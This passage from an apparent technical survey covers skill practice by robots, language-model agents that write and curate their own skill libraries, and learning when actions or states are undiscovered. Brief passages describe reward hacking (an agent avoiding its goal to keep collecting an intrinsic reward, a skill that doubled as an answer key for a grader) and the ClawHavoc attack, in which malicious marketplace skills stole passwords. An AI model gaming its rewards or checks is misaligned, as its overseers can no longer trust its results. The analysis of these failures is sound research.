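In Cleanup, Vats and colleagues compared Deliberate Practice with EES and with practising the fastest-improving skill, the weakest skill or a random one. EES did about as well as Deliberate Practice with 100 episodes, but Deliberate Practice did significantly better than all four alternatives with 150 and 250. The greedy methods kept practising the easiest plan whatever the budget. A larger version had four objects, 22 skills and about 5,000 states, and its best plan needed ten skills. Random practice beat EES there because no single round of practice was predicted to bring any improvement, which left EES with no basis for choosing, while random practice sometimes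 improved a useful skill. The solver took at most six minutes to divide the budget.

The comparison is a fair test of looking ahead, because its version of EES used the same kind of forecast, limited to one round. But the tasks suited the new method, since the harder plans always earned more. Where the easiest plan is also the best, looking ahead would add little. Vats and colleagues report real-robot results only for Deliberate Practice. These show that the robot changed its plan when its budget doubled, but not whether another method would have done the same.

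### Forecasts, future tasks and costs

An agent with a fixed set of actions needs to know how well each one works. An agent that can practise also needs to predict how much practice will improve its skills, which is harder because the evidence may come too late. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, study a simpler problem in which the reward from each option can increase as the agent uses it. Suppose one option gives no reward until the agent has used it for half the available time, and 1 per use after that, while the others never give any reward. The agent has to use up half its time on the good option before it can tell that option from the rest.

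The problem becomes only slightly easier if each use of an option adds no more to its reward than the previous use did. Blum and Ravichandran prove that with *k* such options, no method can guarantee more than 3/√*k* of the best possible reward. With 100 options, that is 30 per cent. The best strategy is to choose one option and stay with it, but *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) points out that identifying that option requires knowing its whole learning curve in advance.

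Deliberate Practice overcomes this limit by using the designers' rough knowledge of how fast each skill improves. If the designers overestimate that speed, the robot may practise for a plan that it cannot master in time. Suppose that D gains 0.05 per round instead of 0.15. After five rounds its competence is only 0.45, so the robot goes back to A and B and succeeds 54 per cent of the time, when five rounds on A would have given 76.5 per cent. EES would have avoided this mistake, because it requires an immediate expected gain from each round. A robot that noticed D's slow progress after two rounds and spent the other three on A would reach 67.5 per cent. Vats and colleagues suggest using cautious forecasts or including the uncertainty in the calculation.

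The agent also needs a distribution of future tasks, because a skill is valuable only for the tasks that use it. Kumar and colleagues showed this by changing only the goal in the simulated toy task. When the robot had to put both toys in the bin, it practised sweeping 110 times on average and never practised dropping a toy in by hand. When it had to put away only one toy, it practised dropping 306 times and never sweeping. The robot used its past tasks as a guide to future ones, so it would practise the wrong skills if its owner's needs changed. It also could practise only skills already in its library.

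The third requirement is a penalty for the harm and delay that practice causes. Deliberate Practice limits the number of episodes, and EES lets the robot practise in its free time without a penalty. Neither subtracts anything for wear on the robot or damage to its surroundings. Kumar and colleagues assume that the robot can never get permanently stuck, and Vats and colleagues restrict the forces it may apply. Delay matters if people need the robot while it is practising. Suppose one task arrives after each round in the earlier example. Over four rounds, a robot that practises A can expect 2.61 successes and one that practises D can expect 2.53, even though D gives the better chance of success by the fourth task. Over five rounds, practising D gives more expected successes, 3.48 compared with 3.38 for A.

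### Rewards for becoming more competent

When designers do not know what tasks a robot will face, they can reward it for competence. Researchers call this reward intrinsic because it does not depend on any external task. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) find four meanings of "competence": having an effect on the world, using a skill, performing a task well and becoming more capable. Each leads to a different reward, and rewarding the last comes closest to treating practice as an investment.

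CURIOUS, a 2019 system in which a robot arm learns to move cubes, uses learning progress, LP, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate. Given N groups of goals, it picks group *i* with probability

ε / N + (1 − ε) × |LP*ᵢ*| / Σ |LP*ⱼ*|,

where ε is the share of choices made at random. Progress is close to zero for goals that are too hard or already mastered, so the agent mostly avoids both. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse.

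A robot using this rule on skills A, B, C and D with ε = 0.1 would at first spend 54 per cent of its practice on C, which is useless, and 28 per cent on D. C would reach its maximum after three rounds of practice, and D's share would then rise to 64 per cent. The robot would waste time on C, but it would eventually find the skill that EES overlooks, because the rule does not require D to be useful straight away.

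The evidence for such rewards depends on what the robot is for. *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) compared how quickly a simulated robot arm acquired a set of skills under several of them. According to the overview *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, rewards for improvement in competence worked better than rewards based on errors in predicting an action's effects. But when Kumar and colleagues measured success on particular tasks, practising the fastest-improving skill did worse than EES. *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* reports that few of these methods have been used on real robots, because they need so much data.

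An intrinsic reward can also distract an agent from its task. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car out of a valley, which it could do only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. When they rewarded it for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. When they instead rewarded increases in the greatest distance it had reached so far, smoothed over time, it learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without any extra reward.

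A reward for competence can fail in a similar way, because a robot that earned 0.3 whenever it raised a skill from 0.6 to 0.9 could let the skill decay and earn the reward again. If the designer rewarded only new records in competence, the robot would gain nothing by letting a skill decay, and the total reward would be limited because competence cannot exceed 1. The robot would still have a reason to practise C until it had mastered it.

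## Language-model agents that write their own skills

The robots in the previous section could practise only the skills their designers had given them. A language-model agent can also write new ones, by recording a procedure as instructions or code and reading it back when a similar task comes up. For an ideal agent, an extra option can never lower the best attainable expected utility. If *A* is the set of options it already has and *b* is a new one, then

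max over *A* ∪ {*b*} of EU ≥ max over *A* of EU,

because an agent that expects *b* to do badly can carry on as before. Yet in a test from February 2026, agents that wrote their own skills succeeded 1.3 percentage points less often on average than they did without skills, while skills curated by people raised success by 16.2 points.

### What SkillsBench measured

These figures come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and cover 84 tasks from professional work, such as comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings or scheduling a factory around maintenance. The agent works in an isolated container, and a script decides whether its result passes. The team tested seven pairings of a model with an agent program, such as Claude Code, that lets the model run commands. Five of these pairings also attempted the tasks with a prompt to write down useful procedures first.

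The 1.3-point loss is closer to no effect than to harm. Most of it came from GPT-5.2, which fell from 30.6 to 25.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 30.6 to 32.0 per cent, and the other three models lost between 0 and 2.1 points.

A later version of the paper has 87 tasks. In this version, one session writes the skills, using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and a fresh session then attempts the task with them. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

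| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These losses are much larger, but they do not show that newer models write worse skills, because both the procedure and the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that eight of the current 87 tasks were not in an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have changed.

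The benchmark also favours curated skills. Its reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and its skills came from the best quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involves finding days when rivers flooded. The task's three curated skills give the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together come close to a solution.

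### How a skill library works

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a stopping condition and an interface for the agent to call it. Suppose an agent has just merged two spreadsheets with different date formats. It could write a skill for any such merge, test it on other spreadsheets and store it with a name and a one-line description. When a later task looks similar, the agent searches the descriptions and loads the full text of the few skills that seem relevant. If the skill keeps failing, the agent rewrites or removes it.

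Voyager, a 2023 system that used a language model to play Minecraft, set this pattern. According to Jiang and colleagues, it gave itself increasingly hard tasks, and when it succeeded at a new one, it stored the solution as code for a candidate skill.

Research has since grown quickly. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) covers two papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Many skills are now written instructions instead of code, often in a format that Anthropic published in October 2025. Agents and users share them through public collections, in which Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in spring 2026. Early systems mostly added skills, while newer ones also revise and delete them. Testing has become harder because the effect of a written instruction depends on how a particular model interprets it.

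### When more options make an agent worse

The inequality at the start of this section compares the best attainable results. An agent can reach these results only if it knows the true expected utility of each option, it can compare options without using any resources, and a new option does not interfere with the old ones.

A real agent chooses by estimates, and the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose an agent's old method works 70 per cent of the time and every new skill works 50 per cent of the time. The agent tries each skill four times and switches to the one with the best record if that record is above 70 per cent. A skill needs three or four successes to qualify, which has probability 5/16, or 0.31. With one new skill, the agent's expected success rate falls to 0.70 − 0.31 × 0.20 = 0.64.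 With ten, at least one qualifies with probability 1 − (11/16)^10 = 0.98, and the expected rate falls to 0.50. The best of the ten records averages 0.86, although each skill's true success rate is 0.50.

The agent's mistake is to treat the success rate in a short record as the skill's true success rate. If it knew that such skills usually work half the time, it could start each one with an imaginary record of five successes in ten attempts. Four real successes out of four would then give an estimate of 9/14, or 0.64, and the agent would keep its old method. When the starting estimate is sound and comparing options uses no resources, extra options again do no harm on average.

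Comparisons take work for a language model, which has to find a skill, read it and decide whether it applies. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 less and less help with 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of 34,198 public skills.

| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
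| Curated, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Whole collection, including the curated ones | 40.1% |
| Whole collection, without the curated ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The fall from 51.2 to 43.5 per cent is the closest test of the inequality, because the agent kept every curated skill and only gained others. It probably failed to notice the curated skills, since the share of attempts in which it loaded all of them fell from 49 to 31 per cent. However, a Qwen model passed slightly more tasks after the team added irrelevant skills (33.7 per cent, up from 31.6).

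With the curated skills removed from the collection, Qwen and another model, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.8 and 2.0 points lower than with no skills. Each condition had only about 250 attempts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Testing a skill before using it

An agent can protect itself by testing a skill before admitting it to the library. Suppose the old method succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A new skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time with probability 0.3, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. Always using the new skill gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. A perfect test would let the agent use the skill only when it is good, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time, the result is

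0.3 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.706,

which is hardly better than having no new skill. The next table adds some rules based on trial runs, assuming that the agent can tell whether each run succeeded.

| When the agent admits the skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.700 |
| Always | 0.550 |
| After one successful run | 0.670 |
| After at least two successes in three runs | 0.684 |
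| After three successes in three runs | 0.730 |
| After passing a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.706 |
| After passing a perfect test | 0.760 |

A good skill adds 0.2 to this agent's success rate and a bad one subtracts 0.3, and bad ones are more common, so saving every skill that has worked once leaves the agent worse off than saving none. A test for choosing which skills to save is useful only if good skills are more than 3.5 times as likely to pass it as bad ones. If the test is equally accurate for both, it must be right at least 78 per cent of the time.

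The loss comes from a rule that admits every skill that passes its test, however weak the test, so it does not contradict the theorem that free information never has negative value. After one successful run, the probability that the skill is good is only 0.49, and its expected success rate is about 0.65. An agent that maximised expected utility would keep the old method, because its success rate is higher, at 0.70.

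### Libraries that keep records

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a library that keeps two scores for each skill. The confidence score goes up or down by one when a model reviewing past attempts votes for or against the skill. The utility score, *u*, follows the results of tasks in which the agent used it:

new *u* = 0.6 × old *u* + 0.4 × average reward on those tasks.

A skill's utility drops from 0.7 to 0.5 if the skill earns an average of 0.2 in the latest batch. Voyager retrieved skills by their relevance to the task, but SELM gives relevance a weight of 0.4 and utility a weight of 0.6, and loads the top three skills. It retires a skill if its utility falls below a threshold or its confidence becomes negative, and prevents the skill's name from being reused. A validation gate keeps a set of changes to the library only if they improve results on a separate set of tasks.

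With Claude Opus 4.6 on a spreadsheet benchmark, the full system solved 56.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 44.3 per cent without skills. When Hu and colleagues removed one part at a time, success fell to 50.4 per cent without the block on retired skills, 46.3 per cent without the utility score and 42.5 per cent without the validation gate. Only removing the gate made the system perform worse than it did with no skills.

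The utility score measures how well tasks went when the agent used a skill, not how much the skill contributed. A useless skill that the agent loads for easy tasks can score 0.9, while one that raises success on hard tasks from 0.1 to 0.4 scores only 0.4. SELM reduces this problem by retrieving skills within the same category of task, but a category can still contain both easy and hard tasks.

In *SkillComposer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write, merge and improve skills, using only examples in which the new skill raised the success rate by a set amount. A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved 56.6 per cent of programming problems without skills and 59.1 per cent when SkillComposer wrote and revised a skill for each problem. With skills from an untrained version of SkillComposer, it solved 56.7 per cent. But when the trained version built its library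 in advance, the Qwen model solved only 54.7 per cent, less than without skills, because a skill that helped on the problems it was written from could still hurt performance on new ones.

*Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much larger gain, raising GPT-4o-mini's success rate on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, from 6.1 to 41.8 per cent. The system makes several attempts at a task, learns which were correct and rewrites the skill before trying the same task again. The gain therefore includes the benefit of repeated attempts with feedback, and is weak evidence of how useful the skills would be for later tasks.

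### How much verification explains

The results so far fit the idea that self-written skills help when they have been tested. The table compares a model using each skill library with the same model using no skills.

| Skills | Test before use | Tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written, SkillsBench | none required | professional | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| MemP, an earlier method | the original run was valid | programming | −9.2 |
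| MemP | the original run was valid | customer service | +2.5 |
| SELM without its gate | none for the updated library | spreadsheets | −1.8 |
| Full SELM | the library improved results on separate tasks | spreadsheets | +12.2 |

The SELM rows are the most informative because they differ only in the gate. MemP, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, shows that the kind of test matters, because a valid run is evidence that the agent solved one problem but not that a summary of its solution will help with others.

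Testing alone was not enough, though. When Hu and colleagues kept the gate but removed SELM's less frequent updates, which look for lasting patterns, and the general skills those updates produce, success fell to 42.7 per cent. One possible reason is again the optimizer's curse, since a library that keeps the best of many versions on the same validation tasks may have kept some that scored well only by luck.

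The SkillsBench failures had several causes. Li and colleagues examined a small sample of attempts, chosen because the conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened the skills, so bad advice cannot have caused those failures and a better test would not have changed those attempts. In one attempt with Claude Code, writing the skill used up the effort needed for the task. In another task, about measuring vital signs by radar, the agent followed its skill, but the skill's checks were too loose to catch an implausible answer. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the items the grading script would check, so it worked as an answer key for that one task.

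Verification also explains little of the advantage of curated skills. The curated skills that helped most supplied facts, such as the right data source or the exact file format. An agent that writes a skill before attempting the task can use only what it already knows or can find in its working environment. If those facts are missing, testing the skill may lead the agent to reject a bad procedure but won't supply them.

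Tests of success can also miss other kinds of harm. A skill that completes its task while copying the user's passwords would pass every test in this section. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a public marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

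## Learning when some actions and states are undiscovered

The language-model agents in the previous section wrote skills for tasks they had already met, and the hard part was telling good skills from bad ones. An agent can also lack an action that nobody has written down, so it has nothing to test. In the earlier pump example, an agent that knows only how to run a worn pump earns 3 per step. If it repaired the pump whenever it was worn, it would earn about 5.33 per step, from an average of two steps of running at 10 each for every repair at −4. The agent cannot find this policy by solving Bellman's equation, because the equation takes its maximum over only the actions the agent already knows.

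An agent that does not suspect it is missing actions can only make the best use of those it knows. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) studied when an agent that does suspect this can learn to do almost as well as one that knew every action from the start. "Almost as well" means that, for any positive ε and δ the designer picks, the agent's long-run average reward comes within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

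### The explore action

An MDP with unawareness has an actual set of actions and a smaller set that the agent knows. The agent can choose only a known action or a special action called "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may add a missing action to the known set. It can also have its own reward or penalty, because exploring can use up time, as when a chess player thinks for ten minutes and finds nothing.

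States can be missing too. Halpern and colleagues regard this as an easier problem than missing actions, because an agent that stumbles into a new state can add it to the model and try its actions there, but it can't stumble into a new action.

The discovery probability, D(*j*, *t*), is the chance that try *t* at exploring reveals a new action, given that *j* actions are missing and the previous *t* − 1 tries have failed. By assumption, having more actions missing never makes discovery less likely. Discovery is therefore hardest when only one action is missing, and its probability is then D(1, *t*).

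How D changes with *t* depends on the search. D rises when each failure rules out a possibility, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone. It stays constant when the search is random. To illustrate a falling D, Halpern and colleagues describe a mathematician who looks for a proof and, after many failures, begins to doubt that one exists. This example fits the definition badly because D already assumes there is something to find. A better reason for D to fall is that people try their most promising ideas first.

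### Why the sum of the chances decides

Suppose exactly one action is missing. The probability that *t* tries all fail is

F(*t*) = (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, *t*)).

Since 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*), F(*t*) is at most e^(−Σ), where Σ is the sum of the first *t* discovery probabilities. If that sum grows without limit, F(*t*) falls towards zero, so an agent that explores for long enough will find the action with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

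Now suppose that the sum stays finite and every D(1, *t*) is below 1. The individual probabilities must then shrink towards zero, so some number *c* below 1 is at least as large as all of them. For any *x* between 0 and *c*, 1 − *x* is at least (1 − *c*)^(*x*/*c*), because the two expressions are equal at 0 and at *c*, and the second curve sags below the straight line in between. Multiplying over all the tries gives

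F(*t*) ≥ (1 − *c*)^(Σ/*c*),

which stays above a fixed positive number however long the agent searches. An algorithm can decide when to explore but cannot change D, so no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. The condition that each D(1, *t*) is below 1 rules out searches in which some try is certain to succeed.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the bad case with D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². The chances are 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third, and they add up to only about 0.64 over an endless search. Each factor 1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² equals *t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1), so nearly everything in the product cancels, leaving

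F(*t*) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

The probability of failure is 0.75 after one try, 0.545 after 10 and 0.505 after 100, and it always stays above 1/2. If repair were this hard to discover, the pump agent's expected long-run reward could not exceed about 4.17 per step, the midpoint between 3 and 5.33.

Knowing that exactly one action is missing and how much it would earn does not help an agent discover it, just as a mathematician may know what a proof would be worth and still not have the proof. An agent can use the value of information to calculate that a discovery would be very valuable, but the calculation does not make the discovery more likely.

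If D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the product is 1/(*t* + 1), so 19 tries reduce the probability of failure to 5 per cent. The chance of discovery on each try also shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for the sum of these chances to be infinite.

### URMAX and its quota

When the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to play near-optimally. It extends RMAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002 for agents that know all their actions but not their effects. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough in a state will bring the highest possible reward. It therefore keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it has enough data, then replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies. In each round it either earns nearly the best reward or is likely to learn something new.

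URMAX treats exploring as one more unfamiliar action. It explores in each state up to a quota, then sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity so that it never does so again. The quota is the smallest M for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is an upper limit on the number of states. By the first inequality above, the probability of missing an action that is there to be found is then at most δ/(4N) in any one state, and at most δ/4 over all of them. The rest of δ allows for errors in what the agent learns about the effects of its actions. The quota covers one discovery, so an agent with several actions to find needs a fresh quota after each.

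With one state and δ = 0.05, the sum has to reach ln 80, or 4.38. If D is always 0.05, the quota is 88 tries, after which the probability of having missed the action is 0.95^88, or 0.011. With 100 states and the same D, the quota is 180 tries in each state. The table shows how strongly the quota for a single state depends on how D declines.

| Discovery chance on try *t* | Quota for δ = 0.05 | Quota for δ = 0.025 |
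|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every time | 88 | 102 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 121 | 243 |
| Sum after M tries is ln(ln M + 1) | about 2 × 10^34 | about 10^69 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | none exists | none exists |

In the third row the sum is infinite, so the agent will eventually succeed, but it would take longer than any machine could run. Halpern and colleagues prove that the learning time grows only polynomially if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. They also prove a lower bound on the time any algorithm needs, and URMAX comes close to it.

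URMAX does not need to know how many states or actions there are. It starts with small guesses, raises them step by step, and between increases runs its best policy long enough to keep the average reward high. This works only under the assumption that extra missing actions never make discovery harder. Halpern and colleagues give a counterexample in which D(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*), so the probability that *t* tries all fail is *j*/(*t* + *j*). An agent that knows at most 10 actions are missing needs 190 tries to reduce this probability to 5 per cent. Without such a limit, 190 failures are only weak evidence that no actions are missing, since they would occur 90 per cent of the time if 1,710 actions were missing.

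The quota also doesn't depend on how much a discovery is worth. Suppose the known action earns 1 per step, the missing one earns 2, exploring earns nothing and D is 0.05. One more try loses 1 and brings an expected gain of 0.05 for every step that remains afterwards, so an agent that maximises expected utility should explore only if more than 20 steps would remain after the try. If the missing action earned 1,001, the agent should explore even if only one step would remain, but the quota would still be 88.

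URMAX can also stop exploring too early. If the agent starts 50 per cent sure that an action is missing, 88 failed tries reduce this to about 1 per cent. Another try is then worthwhile if more than about 1,850 steps remain, so an agent with a million steps left should keep trying. URMAX is designed for a long-run average, in which the steps spent exploring eventually stop mattering. A robot with a limited working life needs the expected utility calculation, which takes into account D, the payoff and the time left.

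### A robot that looks for a way to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the theory to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away, in any way it could. An action was a sequence of four postures that lasted about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. Each posture set the six most important leg and ankle joints to one of three positions, so there were 3^24 possible sequences, or about 282 billion.

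The robot was "unaware" of useful actions in a weaker sense than the conservationist who had never thought that her moth might eat native plants. Its program could generate all 282 billion sequences but did not know which were useful, which is more like being uncertain about a very long list than having an incomplete one. D is easy to calculate in this case, because a random search finds a useful sequence with probability equal to the number of useful sequences divided by the total.

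Rong and colleagues ran URMAX for 24 hours in each of three conditions. In two of them, the robot searched at random, with either two or three positions per joint. In the third, a human expert gave hints about which way certain joints move in human walking and how to stand up after a fall. The expert also advised that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. For the ankles, the expert suggested ten positions, because small differences in ankle position determine whether the robot falls.

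| | Random, two positions | Random, three positions | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sequences | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average progress per action | 0.043 m | 0.068 m | 0.084 m |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the fastest was to walk backwards. Rong and colleagues also tried two simpler methods for 24 hours each. Random sequences took the robot at most 0.34 metres before it fell. Searching for useful actions and repeating each one produced only one stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second.

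Rong and colleagues report a top speed of 0.084 metres per second for URMAX, about a quarter of the best known speed for this robot. Their results also give this figure in metres per action, which would make the robot about twice as fast. They write that the number of useful actions rose with finer positions, but their counts fell from 131 to 89. Neither slip changes the comparison with the simpler methods, which fell far behind. But each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The hints were also introduced together with a finer set of ankle positions, which may have affected the results.

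The experiment supports the method more than the guarantee. If only one of the 282 billion sequences had been useful, the quota for a single state would have been about 1.2 trillion tries, or roughly 20,000 years of robot time. The robot learned to walk in a day because many sequences were useful and it needed only a few of them.

Hints help by raising D, the chance that a try reveals a useful action. If a teacher keeps this chance at or above some fixed β > 0, the sum of D over all tries grows by at least β per try. Rong and colleagues prove that the learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones. In their experiments, however, bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

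### An expert who points out what is missing

The hints for walking all came before the search began. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) instead let an expert watch the agent while it learns and comment on its mistakes. The agent may be unaware of some variables as well as some actions. A variable is one feature of the state, such as whether it is raining. The agent cannot observe a variable it is unaware of, so situations that differ only in that variable look identical to it.

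In the default version, the expert comments only if more than 10 steps have passed since its last comment and the agent is doing badly. The agent is doing badly if its average loss compared with the best policy exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, or if it has spent more than 50 steps on one attempt. When it comments, the expert names an action that would have been better than the one the agent has just taken. If this action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list.

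When comments of this kind seem to contradict each other, they can help the agent discover a variable it was missing. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee knows only one variable, whether its owner has coffee. On one visit to the café, the expert tells it that buying would have been better than moving on. On another, the expert tells it the opposite. The owner had no coffee either time, so the two states look the same to the robot. It asks the expert which variable was different, and learns that it should keep track of whether it is already carrying a cup.

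Rewards can reveal a gap in the same way. If the robot gets different rewards in states that look the same, no reward function over its known variables can fit the data, so it asks the expert for another variable that affects the reward. In both cases, the expert can answer by naming one new variable and never has to explain the whole task.

Innes and Lascarides prove that if every variable affects the best choice in some situation, the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the expert's tolerance, whatever the agent knew at the start. They tested the method on two standard problems.

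| | Coffee-Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Variables known at the start | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Actions known at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 14 |
| Combinations of state and action | 256 | 774,144 |
| Steps per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs | 50 | 20 |

The agent learned the best policy in both tasks. It learned more slowly if it discarded its estimates whenever it discovered something, instead of carrying them over into the larger model. Reverse Bayesianism is a theory of how to carry beliefs over when awareness grows. In the coffee task, an expert with a tolerance of 0.5 typically never mentioned the umbrella, because a robot that got wet in the rain was already doing well enough, and the loss was slight. In Factory, where the agent had to shape, paint and join parts, a more tolerant expert slowed learning noticeably.

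In terms of the earlier model, the expert keeps the discovery probability up while the agent performs badly and lets it drop to zero once the agent is good enough. This is a sensible use of the expert's limited time because, unlike random exploration, it directs the search to gaps that matter.

Factory has about 55,000 states. Innes and Lascarides say their agent coped with about a million, compared with about a thousand for the walking robot, but their figure of 774,144 counts combinations of state and action. Factory also has only 14 actions, so neither experiment is simply a larger version of the other.

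The weakness is the assumption that the expert knows the true MDP completely, cooperates and never makes a mistake. If the expert accidentally gave contradictory advice, the robot would look for a variable that doesn't exist. Experts can also lack relevant knowledge. In Innes and Lascarides's medical example, a pharmacologist objects to a prescription because the patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes the drug harmful. Before the discovery, the pharmacologist would have had no reason to object.

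### Giving a new state the average value

An agent that meets an unlisted state with no expert to consult must still act, but its value function has no entry for that state, so it needs an initial estimate. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose using the average value of all the states the agent already knows, then correcting the estimate from experience. Their model, the episodic Markov decision process with growing awareness (EMDP-GA), has a fixed set of actions and a growing set of states. The agent acts for T episodes of H steps, each starting in the same known state.

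The average is more than a neutral guess because the learning algorithm, like URMAX, is optimistic. It keeps an upper limit on the value of each action in each state, chooses the action with the highest limit and lowers the limits as evidence comes in. An action whose limit is too high will get more trials, which correct the error, but one whose limit is too low may never be tried again, so the agent may never find out that it was good. The proof therefore requires every limit to be at least as high as the true value.

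For a new state, Zhu and colleagues secure this with what they call the homeland condition, after a spacecraft that leaves its home planet. With high probability,

V*(new state) ≤ the average of V*(*s*) over all known states *s*,

where V* is the value under the best policy. Suppose three known states have true values of 6, 8 and 10 and upper limits of 7, 9 and 11. A new state gets a limit of 9. Under the homeland condition its true value is at most 8, so the limit is high enough. Zhu and colleagues also show that if the agent started with any fixed fraction of the average, such as 90 per cent, the limit could fall below the true value.

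They measure success by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

The first two terms are the bound for the same algorithm when the agent knows all the states from the start. The third is added because the agent starts out unaware of some states. The bound depends on the number of episodes only through its square root, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and once T is large, quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

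Zhu and colleagues say their bound matches the best ones for fully aware agents, but it does so only if A is at least H × S, because the ratio of the third term to the first is √(HS/A). With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, the third term is about 14 times as large as the first, and the two would be equal only with 2,000 actions. The shrinking average loss is therefore a better guide to what they have proved than the comparison with other algorithms.

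### Testing the homeland condition

The condition must hold again each time the agent discovers a state, so whether it keeps holding can depend on the order of discovery. Suppose the agent knows two states worth 10 each, and two unknown states are worth 8 and 2. Both unknown states are below the known average of 10, so the condition holds at first. If the agent finds the 8 first, the average falls to 9.33 and the remaining state is still below it. If it finds the 2 first, the average falls to 7.33 and the remaining state, worth 8, is above it, which breaks the condition. One bad discovery can therefore make the agent too pessimistic about the states it has yet to find.

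More seriously, the condition limits only how good an unknown state can be, so a state worth −1,000 satisfies it even more easily than one worth 7. For example, a cleaning robot that knows several rooms with an average value of 8 might meet its first staircase. Nothing in the robot's experience distinguishes the staircase from a room, so it initially estimates the staircase's value at 8, with a somewhat higher upper limit. If that upper limit is higher than the best familiar option's, the robot will try the staircase.

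In EMDP-GA, a bad state does limited harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, as the algorithm's initial upper limit of H suggests, even the worst state reduces the agent's reward by at most H in one episode, and the next episode starts from home. The model leaves out losses that end the learning, such as a robot breaking when it falls down the stairs, so the regret bound covers only losses that the agent can make up for by learning.

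Another assumption in the proof makes avoidance impossible anyway. Every action in every state must have some minimum probability of leading to every other state, so that the agent is likely to encounter any given state within √T episodes. For 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 0.002 per step. Even the best policy then enters the worst state in at least 4 per cent of episodes. Regret compares the agent with that policy, so these visits do not add to the agent's regret. The assumption works like a constant discovery probability for states. It seldom holds in real environments, where a careful robot, for example, can stay away from stairs for years.

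The homeland condition therefore provides the optimism that the proof needs but does not protect against states far worse than any known state. A designer who worries about such states would give them a low initial value or have the robot stop and ask for help. Either choice may be right, but both give up the optimism that this guarantee depends on.

### Where the discovery probability could come from

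URMAX takes D as an input, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective probability, so its guarantee depends on how accurate D is. If a designer sets D at 0.05 and the true value is 0.005, URMAX stops after 88 tries when the correct quota is 877, and the probability that it has missed the action is 64 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

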